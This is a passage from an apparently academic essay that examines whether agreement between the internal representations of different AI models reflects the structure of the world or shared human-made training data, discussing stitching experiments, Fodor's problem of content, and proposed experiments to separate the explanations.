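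Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to MAE's weaker planning, saying that its first layers lack information the other models need. That cannot be the whole explanation, because MAE's own last layers succeeded in Wall 56% of the time using the same first layers (66% according to another passage in the paper). The first layers must have contained much of the information, but in a form that the join could not translate well enough for planning several steps ahead. Two networks can therefore succeed at the same task in the same simulated world and still have internal structures that are hard to convert into each other.

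### Shared data as the common cause

Agreement well above chance has some common cause, but that cause need not be the structure of the world. The models in these comparisons learned mostly from things people made, and many models learn from overlapping parts of the internet. People decide what to photograph, how to frame it and what to write about it. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the recording instruments are also designed around human senses. Ordinary cameras record light of about 380 to 780 nanometres because human eyes respond to that range, and microphones cover roughly what human ears can hear.

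Let A be the observed agreement, W the hypothesis that the relation holds in the world, and D the hypothesis that it results from the way people record the world. Agreement favours W over D by the factor

P(A | W) / P(A | D)

Calibration shows that A is very improbable if the models are unrelated. But models trained on the same human records would also agree under D, so this factor may be close to 1.

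Models can also agree on something false. Several strong Go programs, trained in similar ways, lose to the same attack involving rings of stones. Their agreement about who is winning is not evidence that the ring is safe from capture.

The range of the data further limits the conclusion. Models trained on photographs and everyday text agree about dogs and chairs, but this doesn't show whether a model trained only on the motions of molecules would develop compatible concepts. Physicists describe different scales with different theories, and the transition from one theory to another is not always smooth.

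Realists reply that the world produces the shared data, through the same kind of causal chain that links the seasons to the ring of months. A photographer, for example, chooses when to photograph a lighthouse but not what light it reflects. Ramidi and Scharp accept much of this, since they trace patterns in text and pictures back to human experience of the world. On this view, explaining the models' agreement by their shared data is compatible with explaining it by the world.

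I think the reply rebuts the idea that the agreement is merely an artefact, but it does not show that any particular relation holds. In the weather example, lightning does make thunder more likely, but any number of text models could agree that it does so by a factor of 100 when the true factor is 50.

### What the models agree about

Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations share a structure, take no position on whether that structure is accurate, and reject the claim that it captures the fundamental level of reality. In one of their examples, English and Portuguese word vectors both place dragons near serpents and monsters, as would vectors for pictures, but there are no dragons for these representations to match. A realist can correctly answer that stories about dragons are part of the world, but the inference is then about stories rather than animals.

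Their other arguments rely on words such as "hot" and "good", which may not refer to anything fundamental in nature. These arguments count against the claim that the shared representation captures what is fundamental, but Huh and colleagues don't need a claim that strong. They define the shared representation as a model of the probabilities of the events that generate the data, and these events could be storms or harbours as well as the motions of particles. However, Huh and colleagues do suggest the stronger claim when they compare their view with Plato's and mention convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

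Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that agreement between models does not settle what their representations are about. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that dogs normally cause a certain state in a system, but a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case the system is wrong about the horse, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a horse in bad light, in which case there is no error. Two models that both enter this state in response to the same dogs and horses agree perfectly under either interpretation.

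Landau and Keren look for the answer in the state's function, which is what later parts of the system use it for and what counts as success. This is close to Williams's requirement that a system exploit the correspondence between its internal structure and the world. Stitching comes closer than a similarity score to showing such use, because the later layers must use what they receive to succeed at a task.

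Landau and Keren also cite the calibration results as a practical example of Fodor's problem, but the example seems less apt. Chance similarity is a measurement error that shuffling can correct, whereas Fodor's problem would remain even if researchers measured the agreement perfectly.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Ramidi and Scharp suggest simulated worlds in which researchers control the hidden factors and generate several kinds of data from them. Researchers could train one group of models on the same world recorded through different instruments, and another group on different worlds recorded through the same instrument. The shared world would explain any match between the structures learned in the first group, and the shared instrument would explain any match in the second. The stitching experiments could not distinguish these explanations, because each pair of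 predictors had learned from the same simulator and the same kind of images.

Researchers could also plant a shared mistake in the training text, for example by having reporters never mention thunder without lightning. Text models should then agree with each other on the wrong factor and disagree with models trained on direct recordings. Researchers could then test whether larger models correct the mistake using other evidence in the text or only reproduce it more exactly.

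Outside simulations, Ramidi and Scharp propose comparing data from different cultures and species. Agreement between a model trained on human text and one trained on recordings from other primates would be hard to attribute to writing habits, though it could still reflect similar eyes and brains. Using data from instruments that do not imitate human senses, such as radar, would remove more of these shared influences.

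None of these comparisons replaces a new measurement. Researchers could measure a property that played no part in training, and compare pairs of items that many models place close together with pairs that only one model places close together. If the first kind of pair turned out to be more alike in that property, agreement between models would be a useful guide to it. Huh and colleagues report that language models whose neighbourhoods are more like a vision model's also do better on tests of common sense and mathematics. This is weaker evidence, because the correlation concerns whole models and does not show which of the relations they agree on are true.
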